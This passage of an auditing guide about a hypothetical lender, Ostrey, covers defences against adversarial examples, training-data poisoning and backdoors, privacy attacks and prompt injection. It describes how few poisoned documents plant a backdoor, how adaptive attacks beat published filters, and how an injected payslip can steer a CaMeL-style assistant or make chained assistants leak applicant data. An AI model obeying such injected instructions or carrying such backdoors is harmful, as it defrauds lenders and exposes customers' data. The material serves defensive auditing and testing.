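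Ostrey could raise σ to get a larger radius, but a σ of 0.5 already changes each applicant's income by a typical €750, and more noise would mean more wrong decisions about honest people. Berghoff and colleagues report that outside a few narrow settings, certified defences severely reduce performance on ordinary inputs. They also describe verification methods that prove a network's behaviour without adding noise. In 2021, these methods gave complete guarantees only for small and medium-sized networks. A scoring model with a few dozen inputs may be small enough for them, but the language model behind the assistant is too large.

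Ordinary software can help with changes that fall outside the radius. Berghoff and colleagues suggest a redundant check that does not use a neural network. At Ostrey, this could be a fixed rule that sends an application to an underwriter whenever the declared income differs from the employer's figure, whether by €200 or €2,000.

### Data and model poisoning

Ostrey can keep provenance records of where each batch of training data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. If a source later turns out to be dishonest, the engineers can find the data it supplied and retrain without it. However, provenance records do not show whether the data was true when it arrived, so they will not reveal false data passed on by a trusted source.

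Filtering checks the records themselves. The simplest filters remove duplicates and impossible values. Berghoff and colleagues describe a more ambitious method, which trains a model on the suspect data and then examines the model's internal activity for records it processes differently from others in the same category. A backdoor can leave such a trace even when the records look normal. The method worked only in some cases, and they doubt that any automatic one will be perfect, because telling a corrupted record from an unusual one may require human knowledge of the subject. They also recommend measures that don't involve machine learning, such as vetting developers and restricting access to data and training machines.

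Signing a model makes it possible to detect tampering after release. The supplier computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a secret key, and Ostrey checks the signature with the matching public key each time it loads the model. If nobody has stolen the secret key, a valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has altered it since. This costs Ostrey almost nothing. However, like a hash alone, a signature cannot reveal poisoning that happened before release.

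In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners, studied how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

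Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

This undermines any percentage limit in a standard or contract. Suppose a supplier promises that unvetted sources make up at most 0.001% of its training tokens. For the smallest model in the study, that would allow about 71 poisoned documents of average length, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the largest, it would allow about 1,550, six times the number that worked. Because a fixed percentage allows more poisoned documents as the data set grows, a limit should be an absolute number of documents, preferably per source.

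An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter has to submit 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. A high detection rate therefore helps most when Ostrey or its supplier also caps how much any one source can contribute.

An auditor should not use 250 poisoned documents as a pass mark. The main experiment tested one simple behaviour, and a backdoor that changed loan summaries in particular circumstances might need more or fewer. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They also studied only language models, so their figures are weak evidence about Ostrey's scoring model and its tables of repayment records. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where developers adapt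 a finished model with a smaller data set. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Ostrey does not fine-tune its assistant today, but an auditor should reconsider this risk if that changes.

The defender has one advantage against poisoning. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Ostrey retains that advantage only if it keeps its old training data, so that it can screen the records again when better tools appear.

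### Confidentiality attacks

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a trained model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Ostrey would have been almost as likely to end up with the same model if a given borrower had never taken out a loan. A smaller ε brings the probabilities with and without that borrower closer together. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

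To train the scoring model this way, the engineers calculate how each borrower's data would change the model and limit the size of each change to a fixed maximum. They add the changes together, mix in random noise and update the model with the result. They then use an accounting formula to calculate ε and δ from the amount of noise, the share of the data used in each step and the number of steps.

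"Our model is differentially private" means very little without the value of ε, because models with very different guarantees can satisfy the definition. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person borrowed from Ostrey. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, nothing the attacker learns from the model can raise that above 73%. If ε is 8, the limit is over 99.9%, which barely constrains the attacker.

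Ostrey's quarterly retraining makes this worse. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of separate training runs add up, so a borrower whose data is in four models with an ε of 1 has a total of 4. The attacker's confidence could then rise from 50% to 98%. More careful accounting can give a lower total, but an auditor who reported only a single run's ε would understate the exposure.

The auditor also has to check what the definition treats as one person's data. If Ostrey's engineers apply it to single loans, the ε for a customer with five loans can be up to five times as large. δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of borrowers, because a procedure that published each borrower's complete file with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With 100,000 borrowers and a δ of 1 in 100,000, that procedure would expose one person on average.

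The noise that differential privacy adds reduces accuracy, and it tends to do so most for small groups, because a rare pattern is hard to distinguish from one person's data. For a lender, this may create a fairness problem. Differential privacy also does not stop somebody from copying the model through its answers, or protect the assistant's hidden instructions or the documents it reads while running.

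Rate limits cap the number of queries from each account. If copying the model takes 50,000 queries and Ostrey allows 100 a day, one account needs 500 days, but 50 accounts need only ten. The limit therefore depends on how well Ostrey checks who opens accounts. Slowing down copying also gives some protection against adversarial examples, because attackers can use a copy to develop them. Berghoff and colleagues note that attacks developed on one model often work on another, so keeping the parameters secret is not enough.

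Output filtering reduces what each answer gives away. Ostrey can tell applicants the decision but withhold the exact score. For the assistant, a filter can block any answer that contains a known account number or text from the hidden instructions. This catches exact copies but can miss a paraphrase. It is safest to put nothing in the hidden instructions that would do harm if disclosed.

### Filters and training against prompt injection

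An input filter for Ostrey's assistant would usually be a second, smaller model that reads each uploaded document first and blocks it if it seems to contain instructions. The filter is easy to install because it leaves the assistant unchanged. If Ostrey makes the filter strict, it will also block some honest applicants' bank statements.

Other defences work on the assistant itself. Its developer can train it to follow the lender's instructions and ignore commands in documents, or the lender can mark the documents as data and repeat the real task after them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, regard all of these as heuristics, meaning they may work well in practice but cannot rule out a successful attack.

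The most damaging evidence against these defences came in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including filters, trained models and specially written prompts. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

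Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. An ordinary applicant who has copied text from the internet has far fewer resources, and the researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attempts. Ostrey can reasonably keep its filter, but the auditor should not accept a supplier's near-zero figure from a fixed set of test documents as evidence about a determined attacker.

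Five of the authors also helped design CaMeL, a competing approach, and none of the 12 defences was of that type. The results could still be correct, but they aren't evidence that CaMeL would withstand the same attacks.

In December 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. David C presents this as a judgement about current language models, not a proof. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

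David C advises limiting the damage with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. He recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applicants cannot mark their own income as verified, so under this rule Ostrey's assistant could not mark it as verified either while reading an applicant's documents. If Ostrey could not tolerate the remaining risk, David C would question whether it should use a language model for the task at all.

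### Designs that limit what untrusted text can trigger

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a similar design principle: once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns that follow it, each of which makes the assistant less flexible.

The strictest pattern is the action selector, in which the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Documents therefore cannot influence the model, but this also means it cannot summarise them. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the assistant decides on all its steps before it opens any document. An injected instruction cannot add a step, though it can still change what the assistant writes during one. The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which may return only something simple, such as a number. A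 malicious bank statement then cannot affect how the assistant reads the payslip.

A fourth pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's own words from the model's input before it composes a reply, which helps against direct injection. The remaining two, the dual LLM pattern and code-then-execute, come together in CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to Ostrey, the steps would be:

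1. An underwriter asks the assistant to compare an applicant's payslip with their declared income and to mark the income as verified if the two agree.
2. A *privileged* model, which sees the request but never the documents, writes a short program to do this.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the payslip.
4. A *quarantined* model, which has no access to tools, reads the payslip and returns the salary. The interpreter labels this number as coming from an applicant's upload.
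5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against Ostrey's security policies and allows or refuses the action.

This gives a guarantee about the assistant's actions. If the payslip contains an instruction to send another customer's file to an outside address, the privileged model never reads it, and the program has no step that would send the file. The guarantee assumes that the underwriter's request is trustworthy and that the interpreter works correctly, but it doesn't require either language model to recognise an attack.

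The attack that Ostrey fears most could still succeed. An instruction in the payslip might lead the quarantined model to return the declared income instead of the real salary. The program would then find that the two figures match and mark the income as verified. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this "branch steering" because the untrusted data selects a path already in the program. They do not count it as a breach of the guarantee.

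Ostrey could close this gap with a policy that forbids the assistant to mark an income as verified when the figure comes only from the applicant's upload. The assistant would then need either an underwriter's approval or a figure from another source, such as the employer. Without the policy, the attacker gains roughly what they would gain from a well-forged payslip, which lenders have long experience with. A system can run CaMeL with no policies, so an auditor who sees CaMeL in a system description should check the policies first.

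Nikolaou and colleagues observe that CaMeL checks policies one action at a time, so it has no natural way to enforce a rule about a whole task, such as "every file the assistant opens must end in an approval or a referral". They propose checking the entire program before it runs, which can enforce such rules but may reject some safe programs.

With CaMeL, the assistant completes fewer tasks because the privileged model has to plan around documents it cannot see. Sources disagree on how many fewer. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended system. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a much larger loss on 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models they tested, Anthropic's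 Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The lowest figure comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design. It reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that this version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. That 30% completion rate does not show how much adding CaMeL reduced performance. Without any defence, the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested completed from 23% to 89% of the same tasks, so the choice of model could explain much of the result. Their measurements are the better guide, because they ran the same models with and without CaMeL. Ostrey would still have to measure the loss on its own loan files.

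CaMeL may also use more tokens than an undefended assistant. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies a similar design to assistants that operate a computer through its screen, and reports 1.88 times the token use of an undefended assistant. Adding a check against manipulated data raised this to 6.57 times and still missed some attacks.

The guarantee can also fail when several assistants work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three assistants, each protected by CaMeL. One assistant included text from a database in its instructions to another, which treated the text as trusted. An instruction injected into the database then led the second assistant to send applicants' data to an outsider, even though each assistant's own guarantee held. Their remedy passes instructions and data between assistants through separate channels, which lowered task completion by another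 3.2 points on average.

On a benchmark with 949 attacks per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each assistant, and zero with the separate channels. These rates are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero even without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still have succeeded against GPT-5.5. CaMeL's structure is a better reason for confidence. An auditor can examine it by tracing where the text of one uploaded document goes. If Ostrey's assistant ever passes that text to another assistant as part of an instruction, the auditor has found a vulnerability without running an attack.

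Ostrey could also keep its current assistant and have an underwriter confirm every verified income. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. An underwriter who approves 300 incomes a day in a few seconds each is a weak safeguard. Ostrey could detect this from the approval times in the log.

### Defences an auditor can treat as specified

An auditor can treat a defence as specified if somebody has written down exactly what it guarantees and the auditor can check that Ostrey's version provides it. Four of these defences qualify, each under assumptions that the audit report should state next to the result.

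| Defence | What the auditor can check | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Recalculate R for a sample of applications from σ, the number of noisy copies and the confidence level | Attackers' changes stay within R |
| Differential privacy | Read the training code and recalculate ε and δ across all retrainings | The calculation covers all of a person's data; the noise is properly random |
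| Signed models | Verify the signature on the file in use and the check at loading | The key is safe; the model was clean when the supplier signed it |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Trace untrusted text through the system; read the policies; try forbidden actions | Requests are trustworthy; the interpreter is sound; the policies cover every harmful action |

A specified defence can still be inadequate. Ostrey could implement differential privacy perfectly with an ε of 8, or write a CaMeL policy that forbids outside emails but doesn't cover verified incomes. The auditor can confirm that Ostrey has done what it described, but somebody has to justify the chosen values and policies against the threats in Ostrey's risk assessment.

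Adversarial training, poison filters, injection filters and trained resistance to injection do not qualify, because none comes with a precise statement of which attacks it stops. The auditor can confirm their operating effectiveness, but must base any opinion on their design effectiveness on tests. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, those tests need attackers who know the defence. Rate limits are an awkward case, because an auditor can verify exactly how many queries are allowed but cannot say how many the next attack will need.

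*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts ranked the field's most important tasks. They placed protocols for auditing AI systems seventh and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security assessments, so they have an interest in the result on auditing.

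Until such protocols exist, an auditor can use a method that Berghoff and colleagues recommend for safety-critical systems, which is to state a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. For example, a CaMeL-style design could support the claim that "no instruction in an applicant's document can make the assistant send a file outside Ostrey", provided the auditor has read the policies and found no other assistant receiving what this one sends. None of the evidence here is enough to support the broader claim that "Ostrey's assistant is protected against prompt injection".

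## Testing a defence when no test is agreed

Clause 11 of prEN 18282 may eventually set part of the method for testing defences such as Ostrey's injection filter. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective tasks in AI security. Until such specifications exist, the auditor and Ostrey have to write their own test and finish writing it before anyone sees a result.

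### A test plan for the assistant

Ostrey's plan could look like this:

1. **Threat model:** The attacker is an applicant who can upload any document, knows how the filter works and wants the assistant to mark a false income as verified.
2. **Success:** An attempt succeeds if the loan file shows the false income as verified, whatever the assistant's summary says.
3. **Attacks:** The testers submit 300 documents that they wrote in advance, then run ten separate campaigns in which they adapt to what they see.
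4. **Budget:** Each campaign lasts two days and allows 200 uploads.
5. **Pass mark:** The assistant passes if no document and no campaign succeeds.
6. **Records:** The testers keep every attempt, including crashes and attempts that Ostrey considers unfair.
7. **Retesting:** Ostrey repeats the test when it changes the filter or the assistant's instructions or permissions, and when the supplier updates the model.

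Another auditor could dispute any of these choices, but both would at least be arguing about the same test.

Testers should define the threat model first, because a test result has no clear meaning without it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate about a wider population of attacks, which the threat model has to define. Ostrey's testers should see the filter's code. Most applicants never will, but a former employee could pass it to a fraud ring. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) recommend the same for self-driving cars, where auditors need inside access to study the worst case. They add that attacks based on inside knowledge can give a false sense of security if testers don't tailor them to the model.

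Small differences in the definition of success can change the result. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attack succeeded if the assistant completed the attacker's task, but a human contestant's attack succeeded only if the assistant also completed the user's task. Suppose an injected payslip leads Ostrey's assistant to verify the income but also to write a nonsensical summary. That attempt would succeed under the rule for automated attacks but not the one for human contestants. Ostrey's plan counts it as a success because a hurried underwriter might not read the summary.

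Software can check the loan file. If Ostrey also wanted to count misleading summaries, it would need a judge, either a person or another language model, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, a true success rate of a produces an expected measured rate of

ta + f(1 − a).

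If a judge recognises 80% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, a true success rate of 1% would be measured as about 2.8%. When a test finds no successes, missed successes are a greater concern than false ones. A judge that recognises only half of the real successes roughly doubles the highest true rate compatible with that result.

The source of the 300 documents matters too. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a public competition on other models. Attacks that had beaten one of the weaker models, Qwen3 VL 235B, worked 0% of the time on the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If Ostrey's testers collect their documents from attacks on weak models, almost any good assistant will pass.

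The testers can check for this with a positive control, a system on which the attacks ought to work. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that nobody can interpret a clean result without one. At Ostrey, the obvious control is the same assistant with the filter switched off. If 180 of the 300 documents succeed without the filter and none succeed with it, the filter has had an effect. If none succeed either way, the testers have learned nothing about the filter.

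Crashes are awkward to record. If 40 documents crash the assistant and the testers drop them, the result is based on 260 attempts instead of 300. Ostrey should also find out why an applicant can crash its assistant.

A retest needs new documents that follow the same plan. Suppose two documents succeed, Ostrey adds their phrases to the filter, and a second run with the same 300 documents finds no successes. The filter now fits those documents, so the second result is weak evidence of how it will handle the next applicant's document.

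### What no successes in 300 attempts means

A clean result does not mean that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, all 300 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below 1%, but 300 attempts are too few to show that. An auditor can quickly estimate the bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

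A fraud ring can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So Ostrey's assistant could pass its test and still be more likely than not to verify at least one false income for a ring that submits 100 applications. The table shows how the figures change with a larger test.

| Clean attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
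|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Ostrey can use this to set its pass mark. To keep the ring's chance to 5%, it needs nearly 6,000 clean attempts. Ostrey could easily submit that many documents, but making them all different would take a lot of work.

Kaur sets the amount of evidence required by how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose Ostrey considers launching a weak assistant 100 times as bad as delaying a sound one, and at the start considers the two equally likely. The test result should then be at least 100 times as likely if the assistant is sound as if it is weak. If a weak assistant has a success rate of 1% and a sound one 0.5%, that takes 915 clean attempts. Ostrey's 300 clean attempts would be only about 4.5 times as likely with a sound assistant. Kaur works for a security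 vendor, but the calculation is simple enough for anyone to check.

A test in which some attacks succeed also needs a range for the success rate. If six of 200 attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%.

### When attempts are not independent

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent. If Ostrey's testers wrote 30 documents and reworded each one ten times, the 300 attempts contain less information than 300 unrelated documents would. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation. A run without any successful attacks also provides no data for estimating ρ, so the auditor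 has to assume a value and disclose it.

An attacker who learns from each attempt causes a bigger problem. Suppose each of a fraud ring's first 20 attempts has a 1% chance of success. The ring then works out from the refusals what the filter looks for, and each later attempt has a 5% chance. Its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 99%, compared with 63% if the chance per attempt had stayed at 1%.

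For this reason, Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if the tester makes 100 attempts, each informed by the last. One clean campaign puts an upper bound of 95% on the success rate of such campaigns, which is almost no information. Ostrey's ten clean campaigns would lower the bound to 26% if each started afresh with a different tester.

Campaigns can still be worth the money if the testers are good at telling weak systems from sound ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. A single campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against a sound system as against a weak one. If the same testers also broke 85% of sound systems, it would be only 1.5 times as likely. Kaur invented these rates, and real ones are hard to measure. Ostrey could at least have its testers attack the unfiltered assistant first, to see whether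 they can break it.

The independence formula can also exaggerate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. The 63% for Ostrey's fraud ring is therefore a worked example, not a forecast. It would be better to measure directly how often attackers succeed within 100 attempts, with separate results for payslips, bank statements and employers' letters.

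### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large public competition on indirect prompt injection with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant took a specified harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Software usually checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

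By that definition, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the authors work for developers whose models were tested, although the platform hid the models' names from contestants.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to such attacks, because contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger. Ostrey's applicants would know less. But the rates also average over contestants of very different skill, so the best attackers may do better than average even with less information. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer Reflection, the competition has recurred several times, most recently in August 2026.

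Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, which report how they tested a model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for several kinds of task, and the table compares three of them with the competition. Anthropic's figures are for the model with extended thinking and without additional safeguards, except where noted in the table.

| Test | Who ran it | Attempts | What counted as success | Result |
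|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues: competition | Gray Swan, with developers and government institutes | 271,588 | Usually a harmful action plus a reply that hid it | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, by model |
| Anthropic: selected attacks | Anthropic, with attacks from a later Gray Swan competition | 1 to 15, from a set of 1,130 attacks | The model follows the injected instruction | 0.2% with one attempt; 2.0% within 15 |
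| Anthropic: coding | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | The model follows the injected instruction | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic: web browsing | Anthropic, with attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | The same, as confirmed by software | 3.70% of attempts and 11 scenarios; with safeguards, none |

The coding result shows why an auditor should ask for both percentages. The attacker succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in about a third of the scenarios. The successes were concentrated in 13 scenarios, whereas about 27 would have had at least one success if all 8,000 attempts had independently had the same chance.

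For web browsing with safeguards, the attackers failed in all 1,290 attempts across 129 scenarios. The 95% upper bound on their success rate is 0.23% if an auditor counts attempts, or 2.3% if the auditor counts scenarios. The second figure is the more cautious guide to a new scenario, but it still assumes that the new scenario resembles the ones Anthropic chose.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

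Claude Opus 4.5 has at least three published success rates for a single attack attempt: 0.5% in the competition, 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks, and 4.7% in the benchmark that The Decoder reports. Gray Swan was involved in all three. Much of the ninefold difference probably comes from how the attacks were selected, since the competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, while the other two tests used attacks that were proven or unusually strong.

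Success rates can have different denominators even within one data set. Contestants in the competition could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attacks. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, which works out at 3.4%. Its table of success rates gives an overall rate of 12.7%, so that figure must use a different denominator.

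Some sources report the result of a single attack attempt, and others report the best result of many. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that compared one attack method's single output per request with another's best of 392. A method that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

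The type of task also affects how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test with 200 attempts. It also reports that in a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Ostrey's assistant reads financial documents, a task neither test covers.

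Results are also hard to compare between developers. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested rivals through their public services, which may have had them. It also warns that its figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because that model was in the competition that supplied the attacks. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim may help Ostrey choose between the two, but it gives no rate to compare with a pass mark.

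### Using a developer's own test

Ostrey's supplier will probably offer the auditor a test report. The auditor can inspect the design, rerun a sample of the attack attempts or commission an independent test.

Inspection takes the least work and can be enough if the design has an obvious flaw. The auditor checks whether the pass mark was set before the first attempt, whether the tested version is the one in use, and what the attacker was able to learn. Anthropic presents its coding test of Opus 5 as an evaluation against adaptive attackers, but the automated attacker had trained against earlier models. The result is therefore weaker evidence about an attacker who practises on Opus 5.

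The numerator and denominator in a reported rate should count the same thing. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reports four harmful results for 328 prompts. Anthropic had scored five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted harmful results by prompt. A reader therefore cannot work out how often an individual response was harmful, which is what a user would experience.

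A supplier's test usually covers the model but not the system around it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that companies also test uploads, retrieval systems and connections to other software. For Ostrey, this means testing through the real upload page, with the filter on and the assistant able to mark incomes as verified.

Before rerunning a sample, the auditor should check the original judgements, which requires only the stored outputs. Checking a sample of these may not be enough to confirm a clean result. If the auditor checks 60 of 300 outputs at random and finds no errors, as many as 13 of the 300 could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence. Software can check all 300 loan files in Ostrey's test, so the auditor has little reason to sample them.

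The auditor can then submit some of the documents again. A language model's answers vary between runs, and Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when they reran them on the same model. A recorded success that fails on the second try therefore does not prove the record false. Rechecking recorded failures matters more, because a document that works 10% of the time has a 90% chance of being recorded as a failure. The auditor should rerun each of these several times, since a single success disproves a claim that none of the documents work.

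An independent test makes sense when the supplier's design is weak or a successful attack would do serious damage. The new testers should write their own attacks, because the supplier may have trained the model on the old ones. They need confidential access to the defence. They also need a budget set in the contract, so that nobody can end the test early because the results look bad.

### What a clean result does not show

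A clean test puts an upper bound on the success rate only for attacks like those tested. Kaur points out that without some assumption connecting test inputs to real ones, a clean result puts no bound on how often the system fails in use. If Ostrey's 300 documents were all typed bank statements, an auditor could learn little from the result about attacks that use a photograph of an employer's letter.

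It also provides almost no evidence about poisoning, because the test documents are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. Fernández Llorca and colleagues regard reliable backdoor detection as an open research question, and suggest that auditors use several detection methods that rest on different assumptions.

This kind of test also can't reliably detect attacks that succeed very rarely. Kaur calculates that if an attack works once in 100,000 attempts on average, a test with 100,000 attempts would still find no successes 37% of the time. If a single success could do serious damage, Ostrey would do better to restrict what the assistant can do and prepare for a successful attack than to keep adding test documents.

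## What a response plan for an attacked AI system contains

ETSI's baseline standard requires Ostrey to keep and test plans for responding to attacks on its AI systems, but does not specify most of what the plans should contain. Ostrey can take much of the content from ordinary cybersecurity, where companies have written such plans for decades.

### The ordinary plan

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of NIST's guide SP 800-61, organises incident response into six functions: govern, identify and protect, which are preparation, and detect, respond and recover, which are the response itself. The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases, when companies usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

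The guide defines an incident as an occurrence that, "without lawful authority", jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. Doctored repayment records fit that definition, so Ostrey doesn't need a separate definition for data poisoning.

Several of the guide's recommendations apply directly to AI systems. The policy should state which roles may disconnect or shut down a system. Staff should check backups for signs of compromise before restoring them, and remove the cause of the incident before the system returns to use. Investigators should record what they do and protect those records from alteration.

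The guide gives no step-by-step procedures because Nelson and colleagues think such details change too often for a single document. It mentions AI once, in a list of risks that should inform decisions during an incident. NIST has since asked in a presentation whether the existing guidance is enough, and it plans to update its incident response practices for attacks on AI.

### Preparation: an inventory that includes prompts and data

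An ordinary inventory lists hardware, software, data and suppliers' services. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which maps NIST's six functions to AI systems, adds models, datasets, prompts and the components they depend on. For Ostrey's assistant, the entry would cover the supplier's model version, the hidden instructions, the policy library, the filter and the assistant's power to mark incomes as verified. For the scoring model, it would cover each training dataset, the code that prepares the inputs and the approval thresholds.

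The inventory should also record which people and tools use the system's outputs. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe an imagined attack on an electricity operator's assistant in which other tools reuse the assistant's wrong advice and delay containment. If Ostrey's collections team also uses the scoring model's estimates, suspending automatic approvals will not stop a poisoned estimate from affecting whom the team calls.

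Suppliers need their own part of the plan. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts define who does what in an incident, including what a supplier may do on its customer's behalf. Ostrey's contract should also settle how long the supplier will keep an older version of the assistant's model available, because Ostrey may otherwise have no earlier version to return to. Thapa and colleagues, who count financial services as critical infrastructure, find that existing frameworks give operators of such infrastructure little guidance on models that a vendor controls.

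### Detection: wrong output and no alarm

Ordinary detection relies on signs such as malware, failed logins or unusual network traffic. A poisoned credit-scoring model produces none of these. It runs normally but approves the wrong people, so the first sign may be a missed payment a month later. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends watching for statistical drift, known jailbreak patterns and signs of leaking data, and taking reports from users and vendors.

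Totals can hide an attack. Suppose Ostrey's assistant reads 500 applications a week and normally marks 62% of incomes as verified. That share varies by chance from week to week, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If a fraud ring gets ten false incomes verified, the share rises by 2 points, which nobody would notice. Checking each application works better, either with a rule that compares the income with the employer's figure or by having an underwriter report each correction.

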